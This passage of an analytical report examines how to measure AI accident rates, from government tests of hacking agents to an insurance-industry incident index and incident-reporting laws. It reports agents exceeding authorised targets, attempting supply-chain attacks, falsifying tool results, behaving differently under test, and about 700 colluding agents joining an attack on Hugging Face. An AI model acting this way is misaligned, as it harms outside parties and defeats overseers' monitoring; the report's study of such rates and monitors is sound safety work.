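AISI measured only the middle term, 0.082. If one run in 10,000 resembles the July exercise and safeguards let through a tenth of the unsanctioned actions, the result is 0.0001 × 0.082 × 0.1, or about 0.8 per million runs. If one run in 100 resembles the exercise and safeguards let through half of the actions, the result is 410 per million, 500 times as high. Both results could be too low, because they leave out unauthorised actions in tasks AISI didn't test, such as bookkeeping.

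A model may also behave differently if it works out that it is being tested, which AISI considers the main limitation of its September results. It might behave better than usual because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it believes that its targets aren't real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had already tested whether four earlier models could tell an evaluation from real use and how inclined they were to try. Anthropic similarly says of its own simulated tests that a model may notice a test without saying so, so its silence is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

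A test on the live internet is still a kind of use, and it can hurt people outside the laboratory. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during the company's own evaluations. An attack by an agent under test is as bad for someone who maintains public software as an attack by a customer's agent. The 8.2% is therefore a real per-deployment rate, but only for one exercise at one institute over a few days. It probably no longer applies even at AISI, which has decided to restrict internet access and monitor its tests as they run.

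### What developers can count

The companies that build agents have far more runs to learn from than AISI does. According to The Decoder, the research organisation METR has compiled 44 cases in which a big developer's agents did something their users didn't want, got out of a test environment or fabricated results. We can't tell whether 44 is a lot without the number of runs, which the developers could supply from their own logs.

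OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model, describes a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra drew about half as many higher-severity flags as Sol. The tasks are much closer to everyday work than AISI's hacking exercise. But behaviour that looked serious can draw a flag even if it did no damage, and a simulation can't include everything that happens when an agent works on live systems.

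OpenAI's results rank the two models in the opposite order from AISI's. The second row of the table comes from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which quotes OpenAI's launch announcement.

| What the tester counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed supply-chain attacks (AISI) | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| Going beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48% of the time | 0% |
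| Higher-severity flags on internal coding tasks (OpenAI) | About twice Astra's number | About half of Sol's number |

All three rows could be correct. Astra may stay within bounds more reliably on most tasks and still be more likely to carry out a complete attack in the situation AISI simulated. OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or otherwise misaligned actions in realistic browsing and office tests. A company that wants help with office work would reasonably give more weight to those tests, while the maintainer of a popular software project might care more about AISI's. A single rate of "unauthorised actions per run" would combine completed attacks with minor oversteps and mostly reflect whichever was more common.

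Monitoring agents in real use avoids the difficulty of designing a realistic test, but the monitor may miss violations, which would make the count too low. Suppose a developer monitors a million runs and its staff confirm 60 of the monitor's flags as real violations. The true rate is 75 per million runs if the monitor catches 80% of violations, but 300 if it catches only 20%. The developer could estimate the share caught by planting known violations and counting how many the monitor flags, or by having people read a random sample of runs the monitor didn't flag. An AISI team stress-tests the internal monitors of leading AI companies, which could help show how many violations those monitors miss.

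The catch rate might also fall as agents become more capable. In the investigation of an attack on Hugging Face in July, about 7% of the agents' transcripts contained tool results that an agent had falsified. The falsifications that investigators noticed were small trials, and an automated search had missed some of them. A developer that relied on such transcripts could report a falling violation rate because its agents had become better at hiding violations.

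### Seven hundred agents and one attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

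By the airlines' method this would be one accident, because one company suffered one breach. Waymo counts each of its vehicles in a crash, so by its method this would be 700 accidents, one for each run that went wrong. An analyst who counted actions instead would get about 17,600, the number of attack actions Hugging Face reconstructed from its logs.

The rate also depends on the choice of denominator. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, so the share that joined the attack would be 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and 0.8% if there were 90,000. The share was 58% among agents that used the message board, and over 90% among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

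These figures are hard to reconcile with independent events. Wijk and colleagues found that hundreds of agents switched from other projects to the attack on 11 July, after one agent had shown the others a way in. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Each agent's decision therefore depended on what the others were doing, which violates the Poisson calculation's assumption of independence.

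Counting one event instead of 700 makes the interval much wider relative to the count. For 700 independent events, the Poisson limits are about 649 and 754, both within 8% of the count. For one event, the limits are about 0.03 and 5.6, and the upper limit is 220 times the lower. To estimate how many such attacks to expect from another round of testing under the same conditions, OpenAI would have to use the interval for one event.

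Even weak dependence removes most of the information in a large sample. By the same correction as for responses in one conversation, n runs that all share a correlation of ρ are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.01, 1,200 runs are worth about 92. A million runs with the same correlation are worth about 100, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. A developer that announced a very low rate after a million clean runs might therefore have much less evidence than it seemed, if something common to all of them, such as a faulty package or a shared message board, could have made many fail together.

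Counting accidents per run also assumes that twice as many runs will cause twice as many accidents. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached several milestones that they probably could not have reached alone, partly because some were willing to fail their own tasks to get information for the group. The same 1,200 agents might never have broken into Hugging Face if OpenAI had run them one at a time. In that case, a rate from isolated runs would be too low for agents that work together, however many runs were measured.

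Agents in AISI's 122 runs also had some contact with other agents. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used what it had left. According to OpenAI, Sol's two actions involved something that another company's agent had left in public. AISI says the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. If "a few" means three, the rate is 2.5 incidents per 100 runs, with an interval of about 0.5 to 7.2. That is less than a third of the 8.2% we get by treating all ten runs as separate.

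Agents that have no contact with one another can still fail alike because they are copies of the same model. How much this matters depends on what we want to estimate. Repeated runs of Mythos 5 are like repeated tosses of one bent coin. If the runs are otherwise independent, the usual interval is a fair guide to how often Mythos 5 will go out of bounds in this exercise. But 1,000 more tosses would tell us nothing about the next coin. To predict what an untested model will do, we have to treat each model as one observation, and two of the seven had at least one unsanctioned action. That gives 29%, with an interval from 8% to 64%. (Even this is generous, since the five models with clean records averaged only about nine runs each.)

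Knowing how capable the next model is may not help much either. In July, AISI published the share of hacking tests in which each of several models tried to cheat. All of them sometimes did, but the more capable models did not try consistently more or less often. AISI thinks the details of training probably matter more than capability.

A shared model also makes accidents harder to insure, because one fault can strike many policyholders at once.

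### Minutes, hours and days

A flight from London to Paris and one from London to Sydney each count as one flight, but the mix of short and long flights changes slowly. Agents' tasks are getting longer much faster. AISI reports that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up.

Longer runs give an agent more time to do something unauthorised. In an invented example, a company uses agents for half-hour tasks one year and 20-hour tasks the next.

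| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours per run | 0.5 | 20 |
| Total hours | 500 | 20,000 |
| Runs with an unauthorised action | 5 | 60 |
| Rate per 100 runs | 0.5 | 6 |
| Rate per 1,000 hours | 10 | 3 |

The rate per run is 12 times as high in the second year, but the rate per hour is 70% lower. A manager about to start a 20-hour task needs the rate per run, because it gives the chance that the task will go wrong. An engineer who wants to know whether the agents' behaviour has improved needs something closer to the rate per hour.

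We can separate the effect of length from the effect of behaviour by asking what would have happened if the hourly risk had stayed the same. With a constant risk of λ per hour, the chance of at least one unauthorised action in a run of t hours is

1 − e^(−λt)

The first year's rate is 0.01 per hour, so a 20-hour run would have a 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%, chance of at least one unauthorised action. At that rate, the company should have expected about 180 bad runs in the second year, but it had 60, so the new agents were safer per hour.

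The assumption of a constant risk is doubtful, though. AISI thinks that hard or impossible tasks push agents towards unauthorised actions, and an agent takes time to exhaust the permitted routes. The twentieth hour of a run may therefore be more dangerous than the first. The hourly rate on short tasks would then be a poor guide to the rate on long ones, just as a driverless taxi's record on city streets is a poor guide to its safety on freeways. A developer could check this by recording how far into each run the first unauthorised action came. If most came late, a time limit would prevent more of them than the average hourly rate would lead one to expect.

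Another drawback of counting by the hour is that a faster agent does more work in each one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an AISI exercise in which GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run. The median run took the older model 42.6 hours and the newer one 15.4. If each model took one unauthorised action in every ten runs, and its average run was as long as its median, the older model would have 2.3 such actions per 1,000 hours and the newer one 6.5. The newer model would look nearly three times as dangerous only because it finished sooner. Running an unchanged model on faster chips would also raise its hourly rate.

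Hours are also ambiguous when agents work in parallel. When 700 agents work for one hour, they use 700 agent-hours, but only one hour passes for the staff who have to notice a problem and stop it. Agent-hours are the better measure of how much the agents did, but clock time matters more for deciding how quickly a monitor has to respond.

When comparing two models, it is probably best to count unauthorised actions per completed task of the same kind, since a customer cares about the risk of getting a job done. The two Astra models in the example above would then have equal rates, as they should. A model that often failed and had to start again would have a higher rate per completed task than per run, because the unauthorised actions from its failed runs would still count. This works for a fixed test such as AISI's, but it is harder in ordinary use, where an agent that can handle longer tasks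 is soon given different ones, and last year's half-hour task becomes a single step in a run that lasts for days.

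## One index for all frontier AI, and how insurers price the risk

Deaths per mile on American roads fell by about 90% over the 20th century. The figure mixes lorries with motorcycles and sober drivers with drunk ones, but it still shows that driving became much safer. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar measure for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best. They concluded that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025.

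The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which carried out the analysis. The company has a commercial interest in the growth of AI insurance, because it maintains a safety standard for AI agents and the report recommends that insurers reward customers who adopt such standards. The other authors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, who don't necessarily endorse every claim.

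### How the index works

Nobody has counted all AI accidents or all uses of AI, so Trout and colleagues asked only whether incidents were growing faster or slower than use. To answer this, they combined nine sets of public figures.

| Incidents | Use |
|---|---|
| Entries about generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's disclosures: complaints received and content removed under an EU law, and reports to a US child-protection centre | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
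| Anthropic's disclosures: banned accounts, and reports to the same centre | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI | Tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) across several companies |
| | Business spending on direct access to models, counted twice |

They divided each series by its own 2023 value, so that every series starts at 1, and averaged each column. Business spending counts twice because the other four measures of use mostly reflect consumers. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio was

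3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196

or 19.6% of its 2023 level. There were nearly four times as many incidents, but use had grown about five times as much as incidents had.

The index measures only relative change, so a value of 0.196 could describe a fall from 100 incidents per million uses to about 20, or from 1 to about 0.2. Trout and colleagues state that their sources measure such different things that nobody can combine them into an absolute rate. They also consider their three yearly figures too few to establish a statistically significant trend.

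### Leaving out one or two series

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, to see whether the result depended on any one source. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. When they left out only one series, the 2025 ratio was between 11.2% and 30.9%.

The version that rose excluded press reports and lawsuits and used only the companies' own disclosures. Its incident index reached 145.8 instead of 3.77. The paper attributes this partly to missing data, and the data for 2023 are thin. Anthropic has no figure for banned accounts that year, and it sent no reports to the child-protection centre, so growth in reports can't be calculated from that year's zero.

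The 45 versions are also much weaker evidence than 45 separate studies, because they all draw on the same nine series. If journalists and courts both record a shrinking share of AI harms, nearly every version will show too large a fall.

The published numbers don't quite fit the description of the method, either. Removing one of four equally weighted series can raise their average by at most a third, when the removed series is zero. The incident index could therefore rise from 3.77 to 5.03 at most, but the report gives 5.94 when it leaves out the AI Incident Database. Removing ChatGPT's weekly users could raise the usage index to about 23, or 24 if the series with no 2023 figure doesn't count, but the report gives 33.58. The calculation must differ from a simple average, probably in how it handles the missing 2023 values. Simpler comparisons also show a fall, so the direction of the result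 doesn't depend on this, but there is little reason to trust the exact figure of 19.6%.

| Comparison | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full index, 2023–2025 | 3.77 times | 19.26 times | 19.6% |
| Press reports and business spending, 2023–2025 | About 2.2 times | About 25 times | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | About 3 times | About 25 times | 12.1% |
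| OpenAI's disclosures and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 87.5% |

Only the last row compares incidents and use at the same company. Its ratio fell by an eighth in a year, while the full index fell by an average of 56% a year. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was getting better at finding violations, which would hide some of the improvement. That is plausible, but the small drop could also mean that ChatGPT became only slightly safer per message.

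### Bans, lawsuits and press reports

The incident index averages events that have little in common. A banned account may mean a company stopped someone before any harm occurred. Lawsuits are allegations, and some are about copyright. If a newspaper sues a company for training a model on its articles, the alleged harm happened before anyone talked to the model, so the number of conversations doesn't measure exposure to it.

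Bans also rise when a company becomes stricter, so an effort to make a chatbot safer can raise the index. OpenAI's data shows how much company policy can matter. OpenAI withdrew a feature that let search engines find shared conversations, and removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals make up over 80% of the actions it took on its own initiative in its 2024 figures. Trout and colleagues reasonably left them out, because otherwise one policy change would have outweighed everything else OpenAI did.

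They argue that counting prevented harms makes their conclusion more cautious because it inflates the number of incidents. But an overcount, like an undercount, affects growth only if its share of the total changes.

Public interest in AI leads journalists to report more incidents, but as AI becomes routine they may ignore failures that would once have made the news. Trout and colleagues suspect that the second effect is much larger, which would exaggerate the fall in the ratio. If the share of incidents that anyone records had dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level, for example from 10% to 2%, that drop alone would account for the whole decline in the index.

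Databases with better sources can avoid much of this problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that American aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, and most of its top contributors come from civil society groups rather than from companies or government agencies that might see failures that never reach the press.

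### Users, tokens and spending

The available measures of AI use count different things. The number of users shows how many people have tried a product but not how much they rely on it. Tokens measure computing more than activity, because a model that reasons at length before answering can use many times more tokens on the same question. Google's total also includes the AI in its search engine, which handles queries from people who may not have chosen to use AI. Spending on models can stay flat while use grows, if prices fall.

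An average of such different growth rates depends heavily on the fastest one. If one measure of use doubles and another grows 30-fold, their arithmetic mean is 16. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is only 7.7. With incidents up 3.77-fold, the ratio of incident growth to average growth in use is 24% using the arithmetic mean and 49% using the geometric mean. Neither is more correct, because no one has said what the average is supposed to estimate. Accident rates per mile don't have this problem, even if combining lorries and motorcycles is debatable.

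The numerator and denominator also often come from different activities. Most of the incidents involve consumers, while business spending has the largest weight in the usage index. If a company buys ten times as much access to a model for sorting invoices, the ratio falls without any consumer being safer. This is a worse form of the problem of a shifting mix of uses, because the numerator and denominator may not cover the same people.

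The index also gives every incident equal weight. Trout and colleagues believe that the worst cases are becoming more costly, and they contrast a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with the wrongful death lawsuits of 2025. The index fell by 80% over the two years, but if the average harm per incident grew more than 5.1-fold (1 divided by 0.196) in that time, then harm per unit of use rose, and no series in the index would show it.

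So the index supports a fairly modest claim, that recorded trouble with AI grew more slowly than several measures of its use.

### Pricing a policy without past claims

An insurer has to estimate a loss rate before it can set a price, but the estimate can be rough. Nuclear insurers had very little data when they judged that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that this estimate was the right order of magnitude and that a government estimate of one in 20,000 from the same period was not.

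Insurers usually start from past claims when they price a risk. Trout and colleagues think past claims will mislead insurers about AI, because the systems, their safeguards and the ways people use them change within months. A company's risk can change a great deal between buying a policy and renewing it, especially if the company moves from a small trial of AI to everyday use.

The index's growth rates show how wrong the price could be. If a customer's use and incidents both grow at the index's average yearly pace, use increases 4.4-fold in a year and incidents 1.9-fold. An insurer that charges only enough to cover last year's claims will collect about half of what it needs. If it instead works out last year's claims per unit of use and charges that rate for actual use, it will collect about 2.3 times what it needs and may lose the customer to a cheaper rival.

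Trout and colleagues would price each customer's system with a formula that, slightly reworded, is

premium = (cost per claim × claims per use × uses × system × sector × correlated losses) / (1 − profit margin)

Insurers can estimate the cost of a claim from similar harms that don't involve AI, since a chatbot that copies a protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. Testers can also attack the system to find out how badly it could fail. Tests on the kind of work the system does would show how likely it is to fail. Insurers would measure use directly, much as some car insurers track driving, and would offer discounts for better safeguards. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

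With invented figures, a bank's agent might handle 2 million conversations a year, with 5 claims per million at $20,000 each. Expected claims are then $200,000. A discount of 10% for good safeguards, a 50% surcharge for working in finance and a 20% surcharge for correlated losses bring this to $324,000, and a 10% profit margin makes the premium $360,000. (The formula has no separate term for the insurer's running costs.)

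The least certain number is the 5 claims per million. Tests measure failures, but the insurer still has to estimate how many of them customers will notice, be harmed by and sue over. The Nairobi clinics and the tests of AI agents both showed how uncertain that estimate is. If the true claim rate is three times the estimate, expected claims are $600,000 and the insurer loses money. It could raise the price, cap payouts or leave the market, and AI insurers are doing some of each.

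An insurer that charged by the token would raise a customer's premium when the customer switched to a model that reasons for longer, even if the new model made fewer mistakes. Charging by the conversation or task would avoid this, though someone would have to define what counts as a completed task.

None of this pricing uses the 80% fall in the pooled index. Trout and colleagues conclude from the index that premiums should follow the amount of AI a company uses as well as its revenue or number of staff. They want the rate itself to come from testing each system in the setting where it is used, which makes it a per-deployment rate that uses test results in place of accidents.

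### Many claims from one fault

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply over 80% of the models that businesses pay to access directly. A fault in one model could therefore produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once, just as OpenAI's agents joined a single attack.

Whether claims occur together affects how much money an insurer must hold, even if the accident rate stays the same. Consider 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. Expected claims are $10 million. If the policies are independent, the total will usually be between about $4 million and $17 million. If they all depend on one model and produce claims together, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $1 billion in claims. The accident rate is 1% in both cases, but an insurer holding $50 million can safely sell only the independent policies.

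Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He was more worried that a failure in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims.

For now, insurers cap payouts and exclude failures that begin with the model's supplier. Trout and colleagues think these measures work while the market is small, and that most deployments are still too narrow for one fault to spread far. Many developers also keep a second supplier's model ready in case the first one fails. But the exclusion is hard to apply. If an agent gives a customer false information, nobody can tell without detailed logs whether the model invented it or the company set the agent up badly.

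A contract also has to state how many losses a shared fault creates. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the World Trade Center's two towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should settle such questions in advance, for example by stating whether similar false answers caused by one bad data set count as a single loss.

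### What insurers have excluded and sold

Most business insurance policies were written without AI in mind, but their general terms may still cover harm from it. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies. Insurers therefore carry a risk they have not priced, and they can't easily separate AI losses from others afterwards. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a September report that found most insurers' policy wording still did not mention AI.

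Some insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for it. The broadest removes cover from a company's general liability policy for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and several other large insurers had filed to use these forms or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

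The same article mentions 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states. These come from insurers' filings with state regulators, so despite the headline they aren't a count of policies. AIG told a regulator it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions it had requested. In Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin warns that nobody will know how widely insurers use the new forms until customers renew their policies.

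Some AI exclusions in insurance policies are very broad. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes an exclusion from the insurer Berkley for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. Such a clause could apply to a company whose supplier used a chatbot to draft an email. John Doyle, CEO of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

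A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures such as false answers and leaked data, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive and often narrow, and estimate that the largest deployments will need limits 10 to 100 times as high. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, adds that no admitted product (one from a state-licensed insurer) replaces the cover that the new exclusions remove.

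The exclusions don't prove that AI has no accident rate, since home insurers often exclude floods even though people have long measured how often rivers overflow. The specialist policies show that some insurers will accept a rough estimate of the accident rate for one deployment when the possible loss is capped. They don't prove that anyone knows the rate, because a low limit protects an insurer that has guessed badly.

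Claims data may eventually improve those estimates, but someone will have to decide which claims involve AI. National Law Review gives the example of an AI scribe that invents a detail in a patient's notes, leading to a fatal misdiagnosis. If a doctor read the note and missed the error, this looks like ordinary malpractice. If the software passed the error directly into a prescription, it is less clear which policy should pay. An insurer could therefore record deaths from the same scribe error under different headings.

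### What reporting laws supply

Laws that require companies to report incidents could provide a better numerator than the press. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined what triggers a report under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models. Both laws usually require a report only after harm has occurred. In California, one threshold is that more than 50 people die or are seriously hurt, and another is that damage to property exceeds $1 billion. However, a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls can count without confirmed harm.

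Thresholds that high will produce too few reports to calculate a precise rate. They also exclude harms that are small individually but common. Gomez and colleagues point to xAI's Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexual or otherwise intimate fake images of people an hour without their consent. If a regulator assesses each image separately, it might never receive a report.

New York's RAISE Act will add another set of incident reports when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws seems to require companies to report how much people use their systems. Even if every company complied fully with all three, regulators could use the reports to count incidents but couldn't calculate an accident rate from them. Outside researchers may not even be able to count the incidents, because much of the EU data will go only to the authorities.

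The EU has also delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

A narrower California law, SB 243, may come closer to providing a denominator. It requires companion chatbot operators to report certain figures to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*. If those figures included the number of conversations in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, researchers would no longer have to estimate that number from one week of OpenAI data.

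European financial regulation already combines incidents with exposure. One of its tests for a major computer failure is whether more than 10% of users were affected, so a bank has to know how many users it has. Gomez and colleagues want AI regulators to borrow another practice from finance, in which a bank compares its fraud losses with a normal level and acts when they exceed it. For chatbots, the trigger would be an unusual change in how often a harm occurs. Companies would first have to agree on categories, since OpenAI's signs of psychosis only partly overlap with Anthropic's "disempowerment potential". They would also have to report how many conversations they had checked, because the number of harms found could rise just from checking more conversations.
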